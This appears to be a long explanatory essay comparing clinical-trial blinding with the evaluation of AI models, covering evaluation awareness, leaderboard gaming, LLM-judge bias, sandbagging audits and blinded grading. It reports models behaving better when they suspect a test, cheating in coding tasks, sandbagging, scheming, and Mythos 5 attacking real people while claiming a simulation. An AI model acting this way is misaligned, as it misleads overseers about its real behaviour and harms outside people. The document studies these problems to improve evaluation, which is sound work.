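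Knowing which treatment was given may matter less when every patient gets an active drug. In *Are the results of open randomised controlled trials comparing antipsychotic drugs in schizophrenia biased?*, Leucht, Siafis and colleagues (2024) examined 183 trials that compared two active drugs, 28 of them unblinded. They ran 122 tests for a difference between blinded and unblinded results, and 12 met their lenient significance threshold of 0.1, about as many as chance would produce. With so few unblinded trials, they could have missed a moderate bias, and they still advise excluding such trials from meta-analyses, at least to check whether the results change.

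### How patients find out

Pharmacists can make two drugs look and taste the same. If a trial compares a tablet with an injection, every patient can have both, one of them a dummy. But neither method hides a drug's effects on the body. A patient in an antidepressant trial whose mouth goes dry a few days after starting treatment has good reason to think they aren't taking the placebo. Some trials therefore use an active placebo, which imitates the drug's expected side effects. Patients have also found each other on social media and worked out together which groups they were in.

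Monaghan and colleagues report that blinding succeeds in perhaps fewer than half of the blinded trials in leading journals. Any such estimate is unreliable because researchers seldom check whether blinding worked. They did so in only 16 of 154 placebo-controlled trials of antidepressants.

### Bang's blinding index

The usual check is to ask patients which treatment they think they had, and to let them answer that they don't know. The statistician Heejung Bang devised an index that summarises the answers from one group:

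BI = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all participants in the group

Patients who say they don't know count only in the denominator. If 60 patients out of 100 guess correctly, 20 guess wrongly and 20 don't know, the index is (60 − 20)/100, or 0.40. The index is 1 if everyone guesses correctly, −1 if everyone guesses wrongly, and 0 if correct and wrong guesses are equally common. Researchers often treat anything above 0.2 as a warning, a threshold that Bang calls ad hoc.

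Each group needs its own index, because the bias depends on both. Suppose patients who think they had the treatment overstate their improvement by an amount d, and those who think they had the placebo understate it by d. The treated group's average then rises by d × BI(treated), and the control group's falls by d × BI(control). The measured benefit is therefore too large by

bias = d × (BI(treated) + BI(control))

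In *Random guess and wishful thinking are the best blinding scenarios*, Bang (2016) simulated a useless treatment with an average d of 0.2 standard deviations and got the values this formula gives.

| What patients believe | Index, treated group | Index, control group | False benefit, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses are evenly split in both groups | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Most patients in both groups think they had the treatment | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0 |
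| Most treated patients guess correctly, controls are evenly split | 0.40 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Most patients in both groups guess correctly | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

An index of 0.40 in the treated group is harmless if the controls are just as convinced that they had the treatment, because both groups then overstate their improvement equally. Bang calls this pattern wishful thinking. The overstatements cancel less exactly when the treatment works, and the bias is larger if patients overstate more than they understate. In the last row, doubling the overstatement to 0.4 raises the false benefit to 0.24.

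### Correct guesses without a broken blind

Patients can also guess correctly because the drug has worked. In a hypothetical trial of a drug with no side effects, where no treatment assignments have leaked, 60 of 100 patients recover on the drug and 30 of 100 on the placebo. Everyone who recovers guesses that they had the drug, and everyone else guesses placebo. The treated group has 60 correct guesses and 40 wrong ones, an index of 0.20. The control group has 70 correct and 30 wrong, an index of 0.40. By the usual threshold, the blinding looks doubtful in the treated group and broken in the control group, and it would look worse if the drug were more effective.

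Monaghan and colleagues conclude that end-of-trial guesses about who received which treatment cannot be reliably separated from hunches about whether the treatment worked. Partly for this reason, the CONSORT guideline had stopped recommending this check on blinding by 2010. Researchers can ask for guesses earlier, before the drug has had time to work, but they will then miss anything that reveals the treatment later. Bang prefers to test the blinding in a pilot study, because questioning patients during the trial may do more harm than good.

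### When a model recognises the test

For a language model, the closest counterpart to a broken blind is evaluation awareness, where the model recognises that it is being tested and says so or acts on it. It may then behave better than it would with ordinary users.

This can make an ineffective treatment appear to work. Suppose both copies of the fictional team's model deceive in 10% of their answers when they recognise a test and in 35% when they don't. The untreated copy recognises 100 of the 500 prompts as a test. It gives 10 deceptive answers to those and 140 to the other 400, for a total of 150. The honesty training's only effect is that the treated copy recognises 340 of the prompts. It gives 34 deceptive answers to those and 56 to the other 160, for a total of 90.

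These are the team's original results, 150 against 90, and perfectly blind graders would have confirmed them. With real users, neither copy would detect signs of a test, and both would deceive in 35% of their answers.

Something similar may have happened, to a lesser degree, with deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written rules before it acts. The research digest *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights september 25* describes a study in which this method substantially reduced scheming, the covert pursuit of goals the developers did not intend. Part of the improvement came from the models' awareness that they were being tested.

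### What the current figures measure

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that, in 96% of runs, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning.

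Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that, in Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

Both findings are about suspicion that the model put into words, so they can miss cases where the model recognized a test without saying so. Anthropic wrote that the earlier Mythos 5's awareness was "not always verbalized". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

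Anthropic therefore also examines the model's internals. An investigator uses interpretability tools on each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the evidence connects signs of test awareness to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more as 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. This measure is more closely tied to behaviour than a count of stated suspicions but, as cheema objects, it does not show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

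*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on the effect of telling a model that it is being tested. The models worked in a programming environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat, with or without an opening line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2.

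An evaluator who used only the version with the line would have concluded that the new model improved by 46 percentage points, from 53% to 7%. Without the line, the improvement was 23 points. Even that may be too high, since Fable 5.2 could have suspected a test without being told. The result comes from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. It is still more useful than the 96% for judging an alignment method, because it shows how much test awareness can distort a comparison between two models.

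### Stated beliefs are weak evidence

A model's statement that it is in a test may also be wrong, or have little to do with what it does. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

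Anthropic reports a similar result from its assessment of cybersecurity incidents. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, although it had clear evidence that it was on the real internet and its actions were consistent with knowing this. When the researchers edited the transcript to make the real setting more obvious, the model still took offensive actions.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has reasoned that nothing is real. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a test, because it might have behaved worse if it had thought the situation was real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI agree that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but disagree on whether better training or awareness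 of the evaluation explains the improvement.

### What evaluators try

The obvious remedy is a more realistic test. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises developers to use realistic data and tool responses in test environments, since inconsistencies can reveal the test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues' *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) places the model in a simulated AI company as a research assistant with opportunities to sabotage safety research. It also examines, as separate questions, how readily models distinguish evaluation from deployment and how well they can do so.

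Bang's index could measure that ability. Suppose evaluators show a model 100 transcripts from tests and 100 from ordinary use, and ask which are which. A model that calls everything a test scores 1 on the first set and −1 on the second, which sum to zero, as with wishful thinking, because the model cannot tell the two apart. AISI's 96% corresponds only to the first set. To know whether Mythos 5.2 can recognise an alignment evaluation, evaluators would also need to know how often it suspects one during ordinary work.

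Developers can also check what models do outside tests, as OpenAI does by monitoring its models during training and internal use. If the fictional team found deceptive answers in 18% of the treated copy's real conversations, the same rate as in its test, it could worry less about test awareness. But the comparison is fair only if users ask questions similar to those in the test, and a grader often cannot tell from a real conversation what the model knew. Developers could also steer a model away from thoughts of being tested, but in the GLM-5 experiments even an unrelated vector changed the behaviour under study.

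Researchers can instead accept that models will recognise tests, and train them to behave the same way whether or not they think they are being tested. Anthropic asks for this consistency in its published constitution for Claude. Peralice's experiment is a simple way to check whether such training has worked, since a consistent model would cheat equally often with and without the added line.

### Where the parallel with patients fails

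Patients in a modern trial have agreed to take part, so they know they are in a trial, and blinding hides only which group they are in. If this knowledge makes them take better care of themselves, it should do so equally in both groups, which keeps the comparison fair. Evaluators who worry that a model will recognize a test want to hide the existence of the test. The controls in the 1948 streptomycin trial, who never learned that there was a trial, are a closer precedent for this than patients in modern trials.

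Evaluators want to hide more than drug researchers do because a drug trial mainly has to show that one group did better than the other, while an AI developer also needs to know how often the model will deceive people once it is in use. If the model behaves better when it detects a test, the developer will underestimate that rate, even if the model is compared with a copy that detects the test equally well.

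The fictional team can still use the medical arrangement to test the narrower question of whether its training works, by telling both copies that every prompt is a test. In the example above, each copy would then give 50 deceptive answers out of 500, and the apparent benefit of the training would disappear. The team can also run the same copy on the same prompts with and without that statement, and measure how that knowledge changes the answers. A medical researcher cannot do this with a patient, who would remember the first treatment during the second.

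## What machine learning evaluations already hide, and from whom

Machine learning researchers already hide a good deal from one another, mostly for reasons other than preventing observer bias. The table sorts their main practices by what they hide and from whom.

| Practice | Hidden information | Who must not know it | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests and private leaderboards | The test questions | The model's developers | Fitting the model to the test |
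| Anonymous voting | Which model wrote each answer | The judges | Observer bias |
| Auditing games | Which models someone has altered | The investigators | Overrating a detection method because its users knew the answer |
| Secure enclaves | The test questions and the model's weights | The developer and the evaluator respectively | Leaks of either side's secrets |

### Test questions hidden from developers

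A model can score well on questions it was trained on and still fail on new ones. Researchers therefore train it on one part of their data and test it on the rest, called the held-out test set. Drug trials don't need this precaution, because a drug cannot adapt to the measurement doctors will take.

The protection is strongest when nobody has published the answers yet. CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, has run every two years since 1994. The organisers give each team the chemical sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public. Independent assessors, who see group numbers instead of names, then compare the teams' predictions with the structures measured in laboratories. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 competed as group 427, but its predictions were so accurate that the assessor Andrei Lupas guessed whose they were. Patients who recover in a blinded trial can likewise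 guess that they had the real drug. Lupas's guess probably did little harm, because CASP's main scores come from measured distances between atoms.

Benchmarks for language models usually reuse their questions, so somebody has to keep the questions secret. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) cites Scale AI as an example of a company that runs its own private leaderboard. Outsiders have to trust such a company, and Scale AI also sells training data to AI developers.

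Developers can also exploit a secret test without seeing its questions. If they submit 20 versions of a model and see each score, they can pick the version that happens to suit the test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into a score for each model, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes.

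Arena let developers test unreleased versions privately and publish only the score of the one they chose to release. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4. To see what a developer could gain, they entered two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

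LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the two scores have overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference is noise. That is true, but a developer who publishes only the higher score takes advantage of the noise. Each score had an interval of roughly ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. The highest score among 27 identical copies would on average be two standard errors too high, or about 21 points.

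More votes reduce the noise, and LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues give much larger but conflicting figures from a simulation. They report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another, although testing more versions should never produce a smaller gain. LMArena points out that the result also depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose. The simulation shows how the bias arises but is poor evidence of its size.

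Arena's policy in force since April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several anonymous versions. If they release one, its score is preliminary until enough new votes come in. As with the best of several training runs, new votes remove the luck but not the advantage of having had more versions to choose from. Singh's team also entered two different versions of a larger model that had both done well in internal tests. The two versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between, and a gap that wide is harder to attribute to noise.

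LMArena approves of developers finding their best version this way. That is reasonable for a company choosing a product, but it makes the leaderboard a poor guide to whether one training method beats another, unless both had the same number of attempts. Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score permanently and to cap the number of private versions, perhaps at three, but the 2026 policy does neither. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but that doesn't affect the argument for publishing every score.

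Arena's prompts do not stay secret either, because developers usually receive the ones their models answer. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI have each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an LLM judge, so the gain may not carry over to human voters.

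### Model names hidden from judges

Chatbot Arena blinds its judges by revealing the models' names only after they vote. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 indicate how much blinding matters. In each, judges saw identical material and only the label changed.

*The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) used 30 pairs of short passages. In each pair, one passage came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells a trivial story in 99 ways, and GPT-4 wrote the other in the same style. The 556 human judges and 13 language models chose the passage that better matched the style. Some saw no authorship labels, some saw true labels, and some saw the labels swapped.

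People chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with true labels and 61.5% when it was labeled as Queneau's. Swapping the labels moved their choices by 13.7 percentage points. The same swap moved the language models' choices by 34.3 points, from 29.8% to 64.1%. The models showed the same pattern when the labels read only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame cannot explain all of it.

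Compared with no labels, true labels cut the odds of choosing GPT-4's passage by 26% among people and 57% among models. The human figure is close to the 29% average exaggeration that Salazar's team found in medical trials, though the tasks are so different that this may be a coincidence. The larger effect among models suggests that replacing human graders with an LLM judge is no substitute for blinding.

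A label can also identify work as the judge's own. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten language models each pick 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 sentences, then rate one another's selections on a 7-point scale. The models wrote nothing themselves, so the selections did not show their prose style. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher when labelled as the judge's own than when labelled as another language model's, regardless of which model had made it. All ten judges rated selections higher under the "own" label. In a second test, on research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 on a 10-point scale but lowered the score for feasibility.

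Even a file name can change an LLM judge's marks. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked three LLM judges to mark four texts for quality of writing, under names such as Document_from_Claude and Document_from_Chen. The typical shift was only 0.1 to 0.2 on a 10-point scale, but this average conceals larger shifts that partly cancel. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, labelling a text as Claude's rather than a rival's lowered the mark of a book extract by 0.56 and raised that of an exam answer by 0.75. A team therefore could not correct such marks by subtracting an average bias. Popov had to include the file name in the prompt, and in a small check, uploading a file instead changed the effect.

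None of these experiments used the kind of label that matters most in an alignment test, such as "after honesty training". A team could measure how much such a label affects its own judge by having the judge grade the same answers twice, with the labels swapped the second time. Removing the labels would be simpler, so the only reason to run this test would be to find out how far to trust earlier results from labelled answers.

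### Why a judge without labels may still favour its own style

An LLM judge can often recognise its own writing. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, gave five models multiple-choice questions about long texts and asked each to explain its choice. The models then judged pairs of unlabelled answers. When the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right, judges were more likely to prefer their own if they could also identify it as theirs (a correlation of 0.63).

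Replacing two words in the judge's answer with synonyms made it harder for the judge to recognise and weakened the judge's preference for it. Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style altogether by having the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, but this strengthened the preference. Without the difference in style, the judge apparently chose the answer it agreed with, which repeated its own earlier mistake. Rewriting the answers can't prevent this, because the judge needs its beliefs about the question to grade at all.

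Some apparent self-preference is incompetence. A judge that could not answer a question will often fail to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model. The judges often voted for the replacement too. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, the researchers attribute about 90% of the measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty. Chae and colleagues also found almost no self-preference in unlabelled selections after controlling for quality and excluding two judges that mostly used only two adjacent scores on each criterion.

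Their selections contained no prose, however, and the preference may return when judges read whole texts. In a second study, Popov had models from three companies write 90 texts and judge them under a neutral file name. After adjustment for each judge's strictness and the writing quality of each company's model, the OpenAI judge scored its own family's texts 0.34 points higher out of 10, and the Google judge scored its own 0.55 higher. The Anthropic judge scored its own 0.28 lower.

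A judge model's preference for its own style could distort an alignment test without anyone noticing. If the fictional team uses the same language model to write its 2,000 training conversations and to judge the results, the treated copy, unlike the untreated one, will have learned to write somewhat like the judge. The judge would then favour the treated copy, even with every label removed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, advise against using a judge from the same family as the model under test. The team should also avoid a judge from the family that produced the training data.

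Human judges have habits that blinding cannot remove. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people grading anonymised chatbots relied more on fluency and tidy structure as the tasks became denser, and let well-written errors pass. If honesty training makes a model hesitate more, such graders may mark it down even when they don't know whether they are reading the trained copy.

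### The answer hidden from investigators

Researchers developing ways to detect a misbehaving model need a model they know misbehaves. They usually make one themselves, so they know what they are looking for. In an auditing game, one team alters the models and another team has to work out what is wrong with them. Medical researchers do something similar when they test a new scan by having radiologists read the images without knowing the patients' diagnoses.

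Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied models that conceal their abilities during tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers rely on such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs. One team prepared five models, including two trained to underperform. A second team of three or four people had to decide which models were underperforming and on which tests.

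To keep the second team blind, the rules barred its members from seeing how the first team had trained the models or trying to work out which public models they came from. Members had to report any information that reached them by accident. A practice game with simpler models let the organisers check for leaks beforehand. In the main game, the investigators did not learn how they had done in the first phase until the second was over.

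In the first phase they had 160 working hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the internals. They classified one of the five models correctly. They caught one of the two underperforming models, wrongly suspected all three honest ones, and reported that the other underperformer was the only model fit for release. In the second phase they had another 80 hours and could also train the models. They classified two correctly, the underperformer they had previously trusted and one honest model. But they became less sure about the underperformer they had caught before, so it no longer counted as a correct classification.

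Tossing a coin for each model would give 2.5 correct answers on average, and one or none about 19% of the time. So five models are too few to show that the investigators did worse than guessing, but there is no sign that they did better. The test needed the honest models, much as a trial needs a placebo group, because a team that suspected every model would have had a perfect score on the two underperformers alone.

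Once they knew the answers, the researchers tried more techniques, some of which looked promising. Taylor and colleagues warn that these later results are not strong evidence that the investigators could have won by using those techniques. People who know the answer can adjust a method until it gives that answer, and then stop. Blind investigators have to choose a method and its settings in limited time, and decide whether to believe a result when another method contradicts it. A reader of a paper on detecting deception should therefore check whether the method found the altered model before or after its users knew which one it was.

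A game like this takes hundreds of hours and yields five verdicts. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a version that other researchers can repeat. It includes 56 publicly released models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. The models do not disclose the behaviour when asked directly. An AI agent replaces the human investigators. It questions a model and then makes ten guesses about the behaviour, and another language model checks whether any is right.

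The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making 896 attempts per set. It succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the model, and 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used another model to generate many varied opening texts for the suspect model to continue. Some tools lowered the success rate, which fell to 22.3% when the agent could also steer the model's activations towards honesty. A developer who tested only the tools would not have learned whether they helped the agent. Several tools revealed useful evidence when the researchers tested them separately but did not help the agent, which sometimes ignored the tool or could not tell the evidence from noise.

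*AuditBench* has weaknesses as a blind test. Every model in it has a hidden behaviour and the agent is not blinded to this, so the benchmark cannot measure how often a tool would raise a false alarm about a model without one. Sheshadri and colleagues also tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, and the overall success rates seem to include those 12. Because the list of behaviours is public, future investigators may have seen it, especially language models trained on internet text. To keep using the benchmark, researchers will need to add unpublished behaviours.

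### Secrets on both sides

An outside evaluator who tests a company's model normally has to send the questions to the company's servers, where they could end up in training data. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model independently, but few companies will hand over a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep both the questions and the weights private.

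They use a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer in which the chip encrypts everything held in memory. Not even the owner of the computer can read it. The chip also calculates a fingerprint of the software running inside and signs it with a secret key that derives from numbers built in at the factory. The two sides proceed as follows:

1. They agree on the software and start the enclave.
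2. Each side checks the signed fingerprint, which would differ if anyone had changed the software.
3. The company sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted.
4. Each side approves the other's code. Either may black out parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the results to whoever the two sides have agreed should get them, and shuts down.

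In the first trial with a company's proprietary model, the nonprofit AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions that no model had ever processed. The protection still depended partly on trusting Google. Google could not remove all of its proprietary code from the software, so AVERI could not inspect everything. The enclave also ran in Google's own cloud, and a Google service verified the fingerprint. The design depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not colluding against a user, but here the cloud provider was also the company that was not supposed to see the questions. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement.

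"Double-blind" means something different here than in medicine, so readers of a report on an AI system need to check who was blind to what. The enclave keeps the test secret from the company and the weights secret from the evaluator. It doesn't hide which treatment a model received, and the trial had only one model and no control. AVERI's staff graded the answers, and nothing in the procedure kept them from knowing whose model had produced them.

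An enclave could also support blinding in the medical sense. It could serve as the fictional team's outside key holder, since nobody on the team could read its contents.

### The method, seldom hidden from graders

Alignment researchers rarely seem to blind the people who grade their main result to the method that produced each answer. Nobody appears to have counted how often they do, whereas medical researchers have classified thousands of trials by who was blinded. Guidance on evaluation does little to encourage blinding. In their main text, Carro and colleagues cover the choice of grader, the grader's instructions and the order of the answers, but not whether the grader should know which system wrote each answer.

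An LLM judge is often blinded more or less by accident, because it sees only the text of an answer, but the engineers who decide which of its verdicts to recheck usually know which model wrote the answer. Many teams already use a script to shuffle pairs of answers, because judges tend to favour answers in a particular position. The same script could replace model names with random codes and save the key where the graders will not see it.

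## Grading blind when the result gives the treatment away

Replacing a model's name with a random code doesn't help if graders can recognise its answers. Medicine has the same problem with treatments that can't be hidden. In a trial of surgery against tablets, the patients and their doctors know who had the operation. Researchers can still blind the outcome assessors by keeping them from learning which treatment each patient had, as Hill's team did with the X-ray readers in 1948.

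Few open trials seem to blind the people who assess outcomes. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* (Kahan, Rehal and Cro, 2015) reviewed 258 trials from four leading medical journals. In 125 of them, some of the people involved knew the treatment and the main outcome needed an assessor. Only 26% of the 125 reported that this assessor was blind, and 51% gave no information. Reported blinding varied little with the kind of outcome but greatly with who assessed it. It was reported in 71% of trials with an independent assessor, 24% of those where a doctor or carer judged the outcome, and 5% of those where patients judged their own.

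### How an open trial blinds its assessors

The usual arrangement is called PROBE, short for prospective randomised open blinded endpoint. "Open" means that patients and clinicians know the treatment, and the endpoint is the outcome that the trial counts. If the endpoint is a stroke, a typical procedure is:

1. A hospital doctor, who knows the treatment, notices a possible stroke and reports it to the trial office.
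2. Office staff collect the scans, clinical notes and discharge letter.
3. Someone who will not judge the case removes every mention of the treatment. The protocol for *Propranolol for familial cerebral cavernous malformation (Treat_CCM)* gives this job to trained staff at the trial's secretariat.
4. Two members of an adjudication committee, a panel that classifies outcomes from such files, separately decide whether the patient had a stroke.
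5. If they disagree, a third member decides, or the committee discusses the case and votes.

*Added Value of a Blinded Outcome Adjudication Committee* (van der Ende, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2021) describes a variant from MR CLEAN, a Dutch trial of a procedure to treat blocked arteries in the brain. After 90 days, a research nurse telephoned the patients, or someone close to them, and rated their disability from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (dead). Nobody had told the nurse who had the procedure, but a patient could easily mention it. The nurse therefore wrote down how each patient was coping, and two neurologists scored a masked copy of that report. A third neurologist settled 75 of the 500 cases. The committee's final score differed from the nurse's in 53 cases, always by one point and about equally often in both groups.

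A third assessor helps most when the assessors make different mistakes. Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, give the example of assessors who each mistake 10% of non-events for events. If their errors are independent, the majority of three is wrong with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. If they all make the same mistakes, the rate stays at 10%. Discussion can correct errors, but it can also let one forceful member decide for everyone. Three runs of the same LLM judge probably share many mistakes too, so a majority vote among them will gain less than the formula suggests.

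### Events that never reach the committee

PROBE's first step is open to bias because the doctor who reports possible events knows which treatment the patient received. A surgeon who believes in the operation may attribute a patient's weak arm to tiredness and not report it.

This gap badly damaged the BIO|GUARD-MI trial, which tested an implanted heart monitor in heart attack survivors. *Arrhythmia monitoring and outcome after myocardial infarction (BIO|GUARD-MI)* (Jøns, Thomsen and colleagues, 2024) explains that the researchers considered a sham implant too risky, so patients knew whether they had a monitor. A blinded committee judged the reported events, but an early analysis still found more adverse events in the monitor group. To find out why, the researchers compared events unrelated to the heart, which a monitor should not affect. The monitor group had more of those too, so its events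 were probably being reported more completely. Patients with a device may have had more reason to contact the trial centre.

The researchers stopped enrolling at 790 patients instead of the planned 1,400. They made extra telephone calls and invited everyone to a final visit to ask about hospital stays. By the end, the difference in unrelated events was small enough to be due to chance.

A committee can also look for missed events itself. *Effects of the Endpoint Adjudication Process on the Results* reports that hospital investigators in a large diabetes trial recorded a main outcome in 2,443 patients. The committee confirmed 2,077 of these and found 48 more by screening everything the hospitals had reported. Kahan and colleagues point out that sending only suspected events to a committee makes little sense, because it assumes that hospital doctors can be trusted when they think no event happened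 but not when they think one did. They recommend sending every case, or at least all but the definite non-events.

Alignment teams create the same gap when a classifier flags suspicious answers and people grade only those. Suppose each copy of the fictional team's model gives 150 deceptive answers. The classifier catches 90% of the untreated copy's but only 60% of the treated copy's, because the honesty training has changed its wording. The graders receive 135 deceptive answers from the untreated copy and 90 from the treated one, and judge every one correctly. The team then reports that its training cut deception by a third, although the number of deceptive answers didn't change. If the team can't grade every answer, it should also grade a random sample of each copy's unflagged answers to estimate how many deceptive ones the classifier missed.

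### How much central review changes the result

On average, adjudication committees change the estimated effect of a treatment very little. The Cochrane review *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* (2016) compared how committees and hospital assessors judged subjective events. Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery (2022), in *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?*, give the review's result for 47 trials as a ratio of odds ratios of 1.00 (0.97 to 1.04). In MR CLEAN, a stroke trial, the odds ratio for a better outcome was 1.60 with the nurse's scores and 1.67 with the committee's.

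Many of the hospital assessors in the committee studies were already blind, including those in nine of the 15 stroke trials that Godolphin's team reviewed, which may explain why these results seem to contradict Salazar's average ROR of 0.71 for unblinded assessors. The Cochrane review also found weak evidence that the hospital assessors' blinding made a difference (P = 0.07). In addition, a committee usually works from files that hospital staff selected and wrote, so it may agree with the staff because their bias affected the files.

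In cancer trials, blinded central reviewers can reread the scans. Brown, Msaouel and colleagues (2025), in *Patient, Physician, and Assessor Blinding in Phase III Randomized Trials in Oncology*, examined 237 large trials whose main outcome depended on when the cancer grew. Of these, 44% blinded patients and doctors, 47% used blinded central review for the main result, and only 16% did both. Another 45 trials used central review only to check the main result. It led to the same conclusion in 35 of the 36 that reported the comparison clearly. This fits the small average difference that Funada and colleagues found between local and central readings.

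Central review can also introduce bias. When a hospital doctor thinks a tumour has grown, the patient may change treatment and have no more trial scans. If the central radiologists disagree, they have no later scans to check, so the analysis can't follow that patient any further. These patients are probably more likely than others to get worse soon, so losing more of them from one group distorts the comparison. Statisticians call this informative censoring. An alignment team would have the same problem if its engineers ended a conversation as soon as they thought the model had lied, so every conversation should run to a length fixed in advance.

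Committees can also reject real events, for instance when a hospital sends too few documents. *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* discusses PARAGON-HF, where the result was borderline by the committee's count but statistically significant by the hospital doctors' count. The result was also significant when experts reviewed the cases again under less strict criteria.

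The case for blinded review is that nobody knows beforehand whether a trial's assessors will be biased. In simulations based on real stroke trials, Godolphin and colleagues found that misclassifying about 2% to 6% of patients in one treatment's favour was enough to change the result. Random errors had far less effect, and in one simulated trial nearly 65% of the events had to be misclassified before the result changed. Review committees in nine trials cost between about £2,700 and £136,000, and roughly £2,300 for each outcome they corrected. That is poor value when the hospital assessors are already blind, but better value when they know the treatment and the outcome is subjective. Both conditions hold in most tests of honesty training, where regrading a model's answers should usually cost much less.

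### A procedure for grading model outputs

A model's answers can reveal its training through a stock phrase for refusing requests, a habit of using bullet points, or simply their length. The fictional team could adapt PROBE as follows:

1. The outside key holder gives every answer a random code and removes all other identifying information, including file names.
2. A redactor who will grade nothing deletes model names and references to the training. The redactor follows written rules that the team fixed before seeing any answers, and applies them to both copies.
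3. A script puts all answers into the same plain format, without headings, bold type or bullet points.
4. The script mixes the two copies' answers and gives each grader a different order, keeping answers to the same prompt apart.
5. It includes 50 answers twice, under different codes, to measure how consistent each grader is.
6. Two graders judge each answer separately, and a third settles disagreements without seeing their verdicts.
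7. After the last verdict, the graders guess which copy wrote each of a sample of answers, and explain what gave it away.

The duplicates can be used to estimate how much random grading error shrinks a real effect. Suppose a grader contradicts an earlier verdict on five of the 50. If errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, an error rate e produces contradictions at a rate of 2e(1 − e). Setting this to 10% gives an e of about 5.3%. Kahan and colleagues show that such errors multiply the difference between groups by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, here 1 − 0.053 − 0.053, or about 0.89. A true gain of 60 answers would then appear as about 54. Duplicates cannot reveal a mistake that the grader makes both times, such as mistaking fluent writing for honesty.

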